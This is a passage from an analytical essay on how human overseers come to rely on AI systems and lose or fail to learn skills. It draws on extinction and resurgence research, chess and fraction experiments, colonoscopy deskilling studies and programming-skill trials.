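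Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce people's reliance on the AI more than errors on complicated ones, because errors on simple diagrams are more surprising. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence against any account in which surprise makes people rely less on the AI.

The participants didn't learn whether their own attempts had worked until the end, so the experiment had no extinction phase. It measured only initial reliance, which was higher after a better record, as one would expect. If the prediction about extinction is right, that order should reverse after a run of failures, with people who had seen one error in ten bidding less than people who had seen five.

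An experiment with chess puzzles comes closer to a test. In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 100 people solved 30 puzzles. They chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI's accuracy fell from 80 percent on the first 20 puzzles to 20 percent on the last ten for one group, and rose from 20 to 80 percent for the other.

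Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed the results in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In the group whose AI got worse, 70 percent of final moves were good in the ten puzzles before the change. The share fell to 21 percent in the first five puzzles afterwards and rose to 33 percent in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable drop.

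A careful reasoner would also have needed a few puzzles to adjust. A wrong suggestion is four times as likely from an AI that is right 20 percent of the time as from one that is right 80 percent of the time, and a right suggestion is equally strong evidence for the more accurate AI. The evidence favors the less accurate AI by at least 100 to 1 once there have been four more wrong suggestions than right ones, which takes about seven puzzles on average if the AI is right 20 percent of the time. The partial recovery came at about that point.

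Only 8 percent of the participants whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse got back to 90 percent of their previous performance. But they had all had a good AI's help earlier, so anyone who sensibly ignored the bad one would only have returned to what they could do alone. We therefore can't tell from the low scores how many participants were still following the AI.

Losing confidence in themselves may make people slower to adjust when an AI starts to fail. Chong reports in *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* that the AI's poor performance in the chess study lowered people's self-confidence, and that their self-confidence drove whether they accepted its suggestions. If people who doubt themselves accept more advice, a failing AI could lead its users to rely on it more for a while.

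The chess experiment had no group whose AI had always been right. To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to train separate groups with AIs that are right 100, 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time, then make every AI give only wrong answers, without warning, and count how often each group still asks for them. Participants would need to see clearly that these answers were wrong.

### Errors that nobody notices

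Outside the laboratory, overseers often don't notice the AI's errors. An unnoticed error reinforces reliance as much as a correct answer does, so extinction of that reliance may never begin, however bad the AI has become.

Shaoshan Liu also reanalysed two experiments that show how easily people can take a wrong answer for a right one. In both, participants made 24 judgements and received misleading AI advice on five of them. In one experiment, 244 people without special expertise judged art, and their accuracy on those five fell from 51 percent before the advice to 34 percent afterwards. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions, and their accuracy on those five fell from 51 to 44 percent. Someone who gives up a correct judgement for a wrong one presumably thinks the AI has helped. Unless they learn otherwise, they have another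 reason to ask it next time.

In benefits work, the correction may come from an appeal. If appeals take six weeks and the overseer handles 200 claims a day, they will have accepted up to 6,000 more of the AI's answers by the time the first appeal arrives. The appeal may also go to another department, and then the overseer never hears about it.

The earlier calculation can include unnoticed errors. The overseer notices a wrong answer with probability *q* × *d*, the share of answers checked times the chance that a check catches an error. A noticed error is still worth 1/(1 − *p*) to 1 as evidence of a breakdown, because careless checking hides errors in the same proportion before and after it. But after a total breakdown, the average number of wrong answers before the overseer has noticed *n* of them is

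*n*/(*q* × *d*)

An overseer who checks a fifth of the answers and catches half of the errors among them will notice one error in ten. If the AI used to be right 99 percent of the time, the overseer needs to notice one failure to realize that it has started to fail, which takes ten wrong answers on average. If it used to be right 90 percent of the time, they need to notice two, which takes 20. Both figures are somewhat too low, because the overseer counts each wrong answer that they check and mistake for a right one as evidence that the AI still works.

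### Making the AI worse on purpose

When the automation's reliability varied, people in Parasuraman's flight simulator caught far more of the malfunctions it missed, so an employer might use a less reliable AI to keep overseers alert. But each failure of a less reliable AI is less informative, so overseers could find it harder to stop relying on the AI when it really breaks down.

Whether the overseer's greater alertness outweighs the weaker evidence from each failure depends on how many more errors they notice. Suppose that lowering the AI's accuracy from 99 to 90 percent leads the overseer to notice half of its errors instead of a tenth. After the AI breaks down, they must then notice two failures instead of one to recognize the breakdown, but this takes about four wrong answers instead of ten. They accept about two of the four, compared with nine of the ten under the more accurate AI,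 so the lower accuracy prevents about seven wrong decisions.

The less accurate AI would add more wrong decisions on an ordinary day than it would prevent at a breakdown. With 200 claims a day, the more accurate AI makes two errors, and the overseer misses 1.8 of them on average. The less accurate one makes 20, and the overseer misses ten. The employer would be accepting about eight more wrong decisions every day to avoid seven at each breakdown, which would make sense only if the AI broke down more than once a day.

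## Giving up or recovering when AI help is removed

During an outage, an overseer has no AI errors to notice. They know the AI is gone and must either work out the waiting claims alone or leave them. Ottenheimer's reading of Liu and colleagues' experiments suggests that people will give up because a constant reward has ended. But other research on extinction suggests that people should return to their old way of working when they lose the AI.

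### Three experiments with a disappearing assistant

Liu and colleagues tested 1,222 people in all. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some alone and some with a chat assistant. Everyone then got three more problems without help. The experimenters had given the assistant the answers, so a participant could get a correct answer by typing a word or two. They removed the assistant without notice before the last three problems, although participants had read at the start that it would be unavailable for some problems.

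On those last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

The second experiment, with 667 people, began with three practice problems to measure ability. The control group had a panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did, so both groups lost something from the screen. The AI group again solved fewer test problems, but the overall difference in skipping was not significant.

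The third experiment used reading questions. After a practice question, people answered five more with or without the AI and then three alone. Liu and colleagues analysed 168 of the 201 participants, leaving out those who failed an attention check or got the practice question wrong. They counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

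The table shows results on the three test questions. For the second experiment, it includes only people who got all three practice problems right. The last column is the solve rate divided by the share of questions attempted.

| Experiment | Solved: AI / control | Skipped: AI / control | Right among those attempted: AI / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
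| 2, fractions (perfect practice score) | 78% / 85% | 7% / 5% | 84% / 89% |
| 3, reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

Skipping accounts for less than half of the loss in each row. In the first experiment, if the AI users had skipped no more often than the control group but kept their accuracy of 71 percent, they would have solved 63 percent of the problems. Skipping therefore accounts for about six of the 17 percentage points lost, and wrong answers account for the other 11. In the reading experiment, skipping accounts for about six of the 13 points.

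Wrong answers are an imperfect measure of ability, though. Participants were paid whether or not they got problems right, so someone who had lost interest could type any fraction and move on.

Unequal dropout could also produce a gap like this. If people who struggled left the control group because they had no help, the ones who stayed would be better than average. To check for this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis of the second experiment using only people with perfect practice scores, and the gap in solving remained. In the third experiment, they removed the two AI users with the lowest scores to make the groups the same size. This lowered the AI group's skip rate from 8 to 6 percent, still significantly higher than the control group's.

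This check also shows that the third result depends on few skips. The AI group skipped about 20 of 255 questions, and the control group skipped two or three of 249. Removing two people eliminated roughly a quarter of the AI group's skips.

#### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

In the second experiment, AI users who asked directly for answers did worst on the test, and worse than they had in practice. Their skip rate rose by 11 percentage points between practice and test, compared with 6 points in the control group and 4 points among people who asked for hints. The difference from the control group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

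All these groups had done about equally well on the practice problems, but participants chose how to use the AI. Someone who mainly wants to finish and get paid will probably ask for answers, and will probably also skip problems when the answers stop coming. Three easy practice problems would not reveal that difference in motivation. To find out whether hints protect people, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some participants to an AI that gives only hints.

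### Whether this was extinction

Ottenheimer objects on flyingpenguin that the three final problems measured how people reacted to losing the assistant rather than what they could do. He calls the assistant an "answer-vending machine" and complains that nobody told participants it already had the answers. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it probably matters little to the result, because the assistant in the reading experiment was GPT-5, which would have answered most such questions correctly without being given the answers.

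His interpretation fits the abrupt end of a constant reward. However, that reward was for asking the AI, while the test measured unaided work, which could still succeed.

The timing also fits his reading poorly. When the first problem without AI appeared, the AI users had not yet made a series of unrewarded attempts on their own. If they were already more likely to skip that problem, extinction of unaided work could not explain it. Three problems are too few to show the gradual decline that experimenters look for in extinction.

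These experiments also could not show a partial reinforcement extinction effect, because participants had the assistant for either every problem in the main phase or none of them. Testing for it would require a third group with help on only some problems.

Ottenheimer relies most on the change from practice to test among people who asked for answers. Their skipping rose by 11 points, but the test problems were harder than the practice problems, and the control group also skipped more on the test. Only about five of the 11 points could therefore be due to how the answer-seekers used the AI. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence.

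In a more promising version of the operant reading, the control group gained persistence that the AI group missed the chance to gain. People in the control group had to work at every problem, and presumably got some right and some wrong. If they could tell which answers were right, their unaided work was on partial reinforcement, and they may have learned to keep going after a failure.

### Time, self-knowledge and practice

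Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. If an answer usually arrives in five seconds, two minutes with pencil and paper can feel like a long time. The effect would then grow with use, because each request makes unaided work seem slower and the next request more tempting.

Ottenheimer accepts this explanation and calls it the formation of dependence. He and the experimenters agree on much of the mechanism but disagree, mainly, about whether the test showed any loss of ability.

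The second explanation is that people who don't work alone never find out what they can do. Someone who overestimates how hard a fraction problem will be may skip it without trying. Researchers could easily check this by asking participants, just before the test, how many problems they expect to solve, and comparing their guesses with their scores.

Lost practice is a simpler possible explanation, and the choice of problems makes it more plausible. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which had also appeared in the main phase. People in the control group had worked through the same problem a few minutes earlier, while an AI user might only have copied the answer. This could explain some of the wrong answers without any change in motivation.

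The change of setting may have contributed too. The control group also lost its panel in the second and third experiments, but three worked examples or a few reading tips are a much smaller loss than an assistant that does all the work. Participants who were annoyed at losing the assistant had no financial reason to try hard afterwards.

#### When people have more reason to try

Students taking an exam do have a reason to attempt every question. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in a course on mathematical proofs, where 75 students got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had access, its students scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the difference was not significant. The estimate is compatible with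 anything from a loss of more than five points to a very small gain, so it neither confirms nor rules out a harm like the one in the fraction experiments.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. The low-cost group asked for help twice as often as the high-cost group. All three groups improved between the first phase and the last, which had no AI. The average gain in reward rate was 1.95 for people who never had AI, 1.66 for the high-cost group and 1.32 for the low-cost group. Lost practice would produce that order, but the evidence is weak because even the largest difference met only a lenient standard of significance.

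AI help can also improve later unaided work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, though they too had chosen how to use it. An explanation of why extinction should make people worse after AI help must therefore allow for some people getting better.

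### Learning to keep going

In *Learned Industriousness*, Eisenberger (1992) proposed that effort becomes less unpleasant when it regularly leads to a reward. The feeling of working hard then acquires some of the reward's appeal, and the person becomes more willing to work hard at other tasks. Rewarding easy work can have the opposite effect, making low effort more appealing and undoing some of what the person had learned about high effort.

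This explanation fits the AI group better than extinction does. Someone who gets 12 correct answers by typing 12 short requests has been rewarded 12 times for low effort. They could become more likely to skip a demanding problem even if none of their own attempts had failed.

The theory requires persistence to carry over from one task to another, and Eisenberger describes several experiments in which it did. Wenrich and colleagues gave some rats food for every trip down a runway and others food for every 15th trip. They then rewarded all the rats for every press of a lever. When the food stopped, the rats that had run 15 trips per reward kept pressing longer.

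Nation and colleagues found something similar in students. They rewarded some students every time they moved a peg back and forth, and others half the time. Later they rewarded all of them for every press of a button. After those rewards ended, the students who had been rewarded only half the time for moving the peg pressed the button more.

Experience of going unrewarded, rather than effort, could explain both results. To separate the two, Eisenberger and colleagues trained rats to press a lever with either high or low force. Some presses in the high-force group were too weak to earn food, so the experimenters made each low-force rat do a matching number of extra presses. The rats later earned food by running back and forth in a runway. When the food stopped, the high-force rats ran considerably more than the low-force rats. Effort therefore seemed to matter apart from the number of responses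 per reward.

Eisenberger expects more carry-over between tasks that are similar or that people put in the same category, such as schoolwork. Disability and housing claims probably meet both conditions.

#### Success that people haven't earned

In learned helplessness, people who have been unable to control something unpleasant do worse on later tasks that they could control. Martin Seligman suggested in 1975 that a history of control should protect people against this. Studies including Jones, Nation and Massad (1977) then investigated what kind of history was needed. *Immunization Against Human Helplessness* (Frost, 1982) summarises this work as showing that people were protected if they had been in control some of the time, but not if they had always been in control.

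Frost then tested whether the order of successes and failures mattered. Students tried to control an unpleasant noise by pressing a button. For 50 trials, one group could always control it, while five other groups could control it on half the trials, in different orders. The next 50 trials were designed to make the students helpless, and Frost then used anagrams to test whether this had worked.

The students who had always been in control became helpless. Two patterns of partial control gave some protection. In one, controllable and uncontrollable trials alternated, which fits Capaldi's idea that failures must be followed by success. In the other, 25 controllable trials came before 25 uncontrollable ones, so no success followed a failure, and Capaldi's theory would not predict protection. A more likely reason for the protection is that the last 25 trials closely resembled what came next,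 so these students had less of a change to notice. The 110 students were split into 11 groups, including the controls, so each group had only about ten people.

Whether people earn their successes also seems to matter. In *Noncontingent Success versus Noncontingent Failure and Learned Helplessness*, Tiggemann (1981) had some students succeed at a task and others fail, regardless of what they did. Both groups were later slower to turn off a buzzer and more often failed to turn it off at all.

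An AI system's answers are somewhat like unearned success, because they are right whether or not the user has understood the problem. But the user does have to ask for them, so success still depends on something the user does. The comparison is closest when the system fills in every decision before the user opens the claim.

In Lamb (1982), *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, people who received unearned reward on half the trials did as badly afterwards as people who received it on all of them. This is a reason to doubt that making help intermittent is enough to build persistence. Persistence seems to come from effort that sometimes succeeds, and an AI outage only creates an opportunity for that effort. An overseer who spends every outage answering email and leaves the claims until the system returns makes no such effort and gets practice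 at waiting instead.

### When the replacement stops paying

Extinction mostly suppresses the old behaviour without erasing it, so the behaviour can return. One way it returns is through resurgence. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* explains that experimenters usually study this in three stages. They reward one response, then stop rewarding it and reward an alternative, and finally reward neither. If the first response comes back in the last stage, it has resurged.

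An overseer who used to decide claims alone has been through something like the first two stages. They were rewarded for working unaided, and then the AI gave them a quicker way to get the same result. Losing the AI resembles the start of the third stage, so one would expect them to go back to working unaided.

Clinicians often see resurgence when they teach a patient to ask for something instead of behaving destructively to get it, and later grant the requests less often. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* reports that the destructive behaviour came back at least once in 19 of 25 such treatments, and after 47 of the 111 individual reductions in reward. Clinicians try to prevent this return, but an employer whose AI system is down would welcome the equivalent, which is overseers going back to doing the work themselves.

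#### How a rich replacement affects the return

Behavioural momentum theory predicts that a richer replacement will suppress the old behaviour more while it lasts, but produce a larger return when it ends. If *R* is the number of rewards per hour for the replacement, the full form of the earlier equation is

log₁₀(*B*ₜ/*B*₀) = −*t*(*c* + *dr* + *gR*)/√(*r* + *R*)

The constant *g* measures how strongly rewards for the replacement behaviour draw the animal away from the old one. When those rewards stop, *gR* drops out of the numerator. The *R* under the square root stays, because the earlier rewards have already added to the old behaviour's mass.

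Suppose *c* is 1, *d* is 0.01, *g* is 0.05, and the old behaviour used to earn 25 rewards an hour. After four sessions with a replacement that earns 24 rewards an hour, the old behaviour has fallen to 4 percent of its original rate. With a replacement that earns 375 an hour, it has practically disappeared. If the replacement stops earning rewards in the fifth session, the old behaviour returns to 13 percent of its original rate when the replacement had earned 24 an hour, and to 49 percent when it had earned 375.

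The longer the rich replacement lasts, the less the old behaviour returns when it ends. If the replacement had lasted 20 sessions instead of four, the old behaviour would have returned to only 5 percent. An overseer who lost a very good AI system after a month would therefore go back to unaided work readily, but one who lost it after several years might hardly go back at all.

*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* compared a short treatment with frequent rewards and a long one with infrequent rewards in the same four patients. When the rewards ended, the destructive behaviour of one patient, Erica, stayed low after the long treatment but persisted after the short one. Because the treatments differed in both length and reward frequency, the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

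#### Differences from an outage at work

The equation assumes that the old behaviour still brings no reward. Resurgence is therefore often temporary, because the animal finds that the old response doesn't work either. Unaided work still gets claims decided, so an overseer who resumes it has a reason to continue. But someone hired after the AI arrived may have no old way of working to go back to.

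*Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which rats that had alternating sessions with and without the alternative reward later showed less resurgence. This doesn't necessarily mean that regular AI outages would make overseers less likely to resume unaided work. The rats had learned that the old lever produced no reward even when the alternative was unavailable, whereas an overseer who gets through the claims during an outage learns that unaided work still succeeds.

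A return to familiar surroundings can add to resurgence. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* describes experiments by Ritchey and colleagues in which adults earned points by pressing on-screen buttons. When the alternative stopped earning points and the original setting came back at the same time, the old response increased by more than the sum of the increases from each change alone. An outage might therefore disrupt an overseer less if the screen went back to the layout they had used before the AI.

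Resurgence research and the fraction experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because they use different comparisons. Resurgence experiments compare a behaviour with its level while the replacement behaviour was still being reinforced, whereas Liu and colleagues compared AI users with people who had worked alone throughout. In their first experiment, the AI users attempted 80 percent of the test problems after the AI was removed, and the control group attempted 89 percent. The AI users gave up more often than the control group, but if they had been leaving most of the work to the assistant, attempting 80 percent is still a substantial return to working unaided.

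### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, experimenters could give people AI help on all, half or none of a series of problems, choosing the half at random. They would tell some people in each condition that the help was ending and remove it without notice for the rest. Some people would take a test without AI straight away and others a week later, making 12 groups in total.

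Using different people for the two tests matters because the first test gives people practice without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which sets out a protocol for such experiments, treats a delayed test as a different measurement if people have already taken an earlier one. It also includes a test without AI before practice begins and suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days.

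The main result would be what *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the skilling effect. This is how well people decide without help after repeated assistance, minus how well they would have decided had they never received any. A negative value means the help made them worse at deciding without it. Estimating the effect requires a group that never had help, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of experience, harder cases and other changes over time.

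The table sets out what each explanation most naturally predicts. "Giving up" means skipping a problem without an answer.

| Explanation | Straight after removal | A week later | Effect of announcing the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a constant reward | People helped every time give up much more than people helped half the time | Most of the difference has gone | Less giving up |
| A shifted sense of time | Giving up rises with the share of problems on which people had help | The difference fades, unless people keep using AI elsewhere | Little |
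| Lost self-knowledge | People helped every time misjudge their ability most | The difference remains until they try alone | Little |
| Lost practice | Wrong answers rise with the share of problems on which people had help | The difference remains | Little |
| Learned industriousness | Giving up rises with the share of problems on which people had help | The difference remains and carries over to other tasks | Little |
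| Change of setting | People helped every time do worst, since the others are used to working without the AI | The difference has gone | Less giving up |

A shifted sense of time and learned industriousness predict similar results in the immediate test. An experiment could distinguish them by adding a group that waits a minute for each of the AI's answers, which would make slow answers seem normal without requiring any effort. If this group gave up less than people who got instant answers, that would support the shifted sense of time as the explanation.

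The test would have to be longer than three problems. Someone who has had AI help on a random half of the problems will go three in a row without it one time in eight, so they could finish the test without suspecting that the AI was gone. A run without help would have to last five problems before the odds of it happening by chance fell below 5 percent. A test of 15 problems would leave time to see what people do once they realize.

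Paying for correct answers would give everyone a reason to attempt the problems, and using different problems in practice and test would ensure that no one benefits from having already solved one.

The experiment would be large but feasible. In the reading experiment, the gap between the AI and control groups was about 0.42 standard deviations. If the gap between full and half help were about half that size, the new experiment would need roughly 390 people at each level of help for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The total would be about 1,200, close to the number Liu and colleagues tested across their three experiments. Testing whether an announcement matters more after full help than after half help would take several times as many people.

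## Losing the skill itself

An overseer who gets claims wrong during an outage may never have learned to decide them, may have forgotten how, or may still know how but not be trying. An employer could tell these apart by paying for correct unaided decisions, then retraining anyone who still did badly. Overseers who improve as soon as they are paid for correct decisions had the skill all along. If the work took weeks to learn and an afternoon's refresher restores the skill, the overseer had probably forgotten it, while anyone who needs the full weeks of training most likely never had it.

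Extinction mostly suppresses a behaviour without erasing it, so extinction research applies only to overseers who still have the skill. It is a poor guide to how people forget a skill or why they fail to learn one.

### Forgetting through disuse

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. The longer people went without practice, the more skill they lost. After more than a year, the loss was about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person after such a gap would do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training.

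Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and skills that depend on speed lasted better than those that depend on accuracy. Deciding benefit claims is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most, so it is vulnerable on both counts. But a year without practice is an extreme case. An overseer who reads the AI's decisions every day still sees claims, even if they no longer work them out themselves.

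Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they stay in the cockpit while the autopilot does most of the flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 pilots hand-fly an instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, but lack of recent practice seems the most likely reason the more experienced pilots had no advantage.

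Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in pilots who rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* likewise identifies navigation and the recall of procedures as the skills that declined. Casner and colleagues' findings on hand control differ somewhat from those of Haslbeck and Hoermann, possibly because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations that would not have worried an examiner.

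In Casner's study, pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying also did worse on the cognitive tasks. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that following what a machine is doing may be a form of practice. If so, an overseer who works through the AI's reasoning on each claim could keep more skill than one who glances at the result.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

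The best-known evidence that AI erodes the skill of experienced professionals is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

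In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial in which the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

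The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent in the 795 earlier examinations to 22.4 percent in the 648 later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

#### Whether the doctors had forgotten anything

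Disuse is unlikely to explain this fall. The doctors performed only 18 percent fewer of these unaided examinations in the second period than in the first, and each still did two or three a week. It would be strange for doctors with 28 years of experience to lose the skill in three months while using it that often.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises a similar doubt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, and suggests that the doctors may simply have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues offer a close explanation. They suppose that doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They also mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping.

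If that is what happened, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it. The study had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been useful evidence.

#### Other things that changed

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani points out that a heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. The waiting-list patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

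The results with the AI switched on make this more plausible. The detection rate in those 734 examinations was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. An earlier trial had found that the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have meant a rate of around 34 percent here if nothing else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that exposure to AI worsens the performance of the unaided group in AI trials, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. But tired doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower detection both with and without the AI.

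The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

In a 2025 letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to this and other letters, described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in Budzyń and colleagues' study.

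#### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

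*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) is a three-year Japanese study in which only half of the examination rooms at one centre had AI.

| Doctors | Unaided examinations compared | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń, 19 experienced | Before AI, and on AI-free days once it was in use | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen, 6 experienced | Before AI, and after its removal | 28.3% to 27.2% |
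| Pedersen, 7 inexperienced | Before AI, and after its removal | 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Okumura, 53 of mixed ability | Over three years, in rooms without AI | No decline |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI could have been from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. Budzyń's adjusted estimate was that the odds were 31 percent lower. The inexperienced doctors may have improved because they had been doing colonoscopies for longer, and their mix of patients also changed.

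Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland was temporary. Their own doctors had stopped using the AI entirely by the time of the last measurements, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Japanese results count against this explanation, because AI was in use in the next room throughout and unaided detection still did not fall. However, *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the doctors with higher detection rates kept improving, so general improvement could have hidden a small loss.

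The size of the growths may explain part of the disagreement. Budzyń and colleagues found no change in advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, which averaged 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Pedersen and colleagues didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres at all. Both results would make sense if doctors who get used to AI miss more small growths but still find the large ones, though there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

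The results were also the opposite of what extinction research might suggest. The Polish doctors had AI in about half of their examinations, while the Norwegian doctors were supposed to use it every time until they lost it. If constant help harmed unaided skill more than intermittent help, the Norwegians should have shown the larger fall, but they did not. The comparison is weak because the countries and outcome measures differed, but it does not support the idea that irregular help protects skill.

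### Never learning in the first place

Students and trainees have less skill to lose, but AI may do the work they would have learned from. The evidence for this danger is stronger because much of it comes from randomised experiments.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some used a version that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others used a tutor instructed to protect their learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers. Grades on the practice problems were 48 percent higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the tutor.

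When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version got grades 17 percent lower than students who had never had access. The tutor largely avoided this harm, even though it had raised practice grades far more than the ordinary version had. One therefore can't estimate the harm to learning from how much the AI improved performance.

Students who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine. An overseer who learned the job with AI may likewise feel more prepared for an AI outage than they are.

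*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a much larger but non-randomised study by Strömberg and colleagues, covering 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The estimates depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would have progressed similarly without AI, which is questionable if struggling students were the first to try it.

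#### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 professional programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had not used Trio before, and they had 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code for both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas the tasks had required.

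The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the other group, and was not significantly faster. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This is bad for oversight because someone who reviews an AI's code mainly needs to see when it is wrong and why.

The experiment measured a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. They also watched the AI group's screen recordings and sorted the participants into six patterns.

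| How the programmer used the AI | Time taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegated all the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Delegated more and more as the tasks went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |

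The programmers in the top row let the AI write the code and still did better than the average programmer who worked alone. Each pattern had only about four people on average, and they chose how to use the AI, so the most curious may have ended up in the top row. If the result holds up, people can learn a good deal from work the AI has done, as long as they stop to make sense of it.

#### Thinking before asking

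*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* distinguished how often people asked for help from how long they thought before asking. In each logic puzzle, participants had to put six objects in order by following five rules. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, some could ask an AI that was always right for the correct position of a random object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request, depending on their group.

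The experimenters measured the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person worked before first asking for help, which they called the solo share. Suppose two people each spend two minutes on a puzzle and make three requests. If one first asks after 10 seconds and the other after 90, their solo shares are 8 and 75 percent, although they got the same amount of help.

People who worked solo for a larger share of the time improved more between the first and last phases, both without AI. Each extra minute of solo work over the 20 minutes was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests did not predict improvement after controlling for initial ability.

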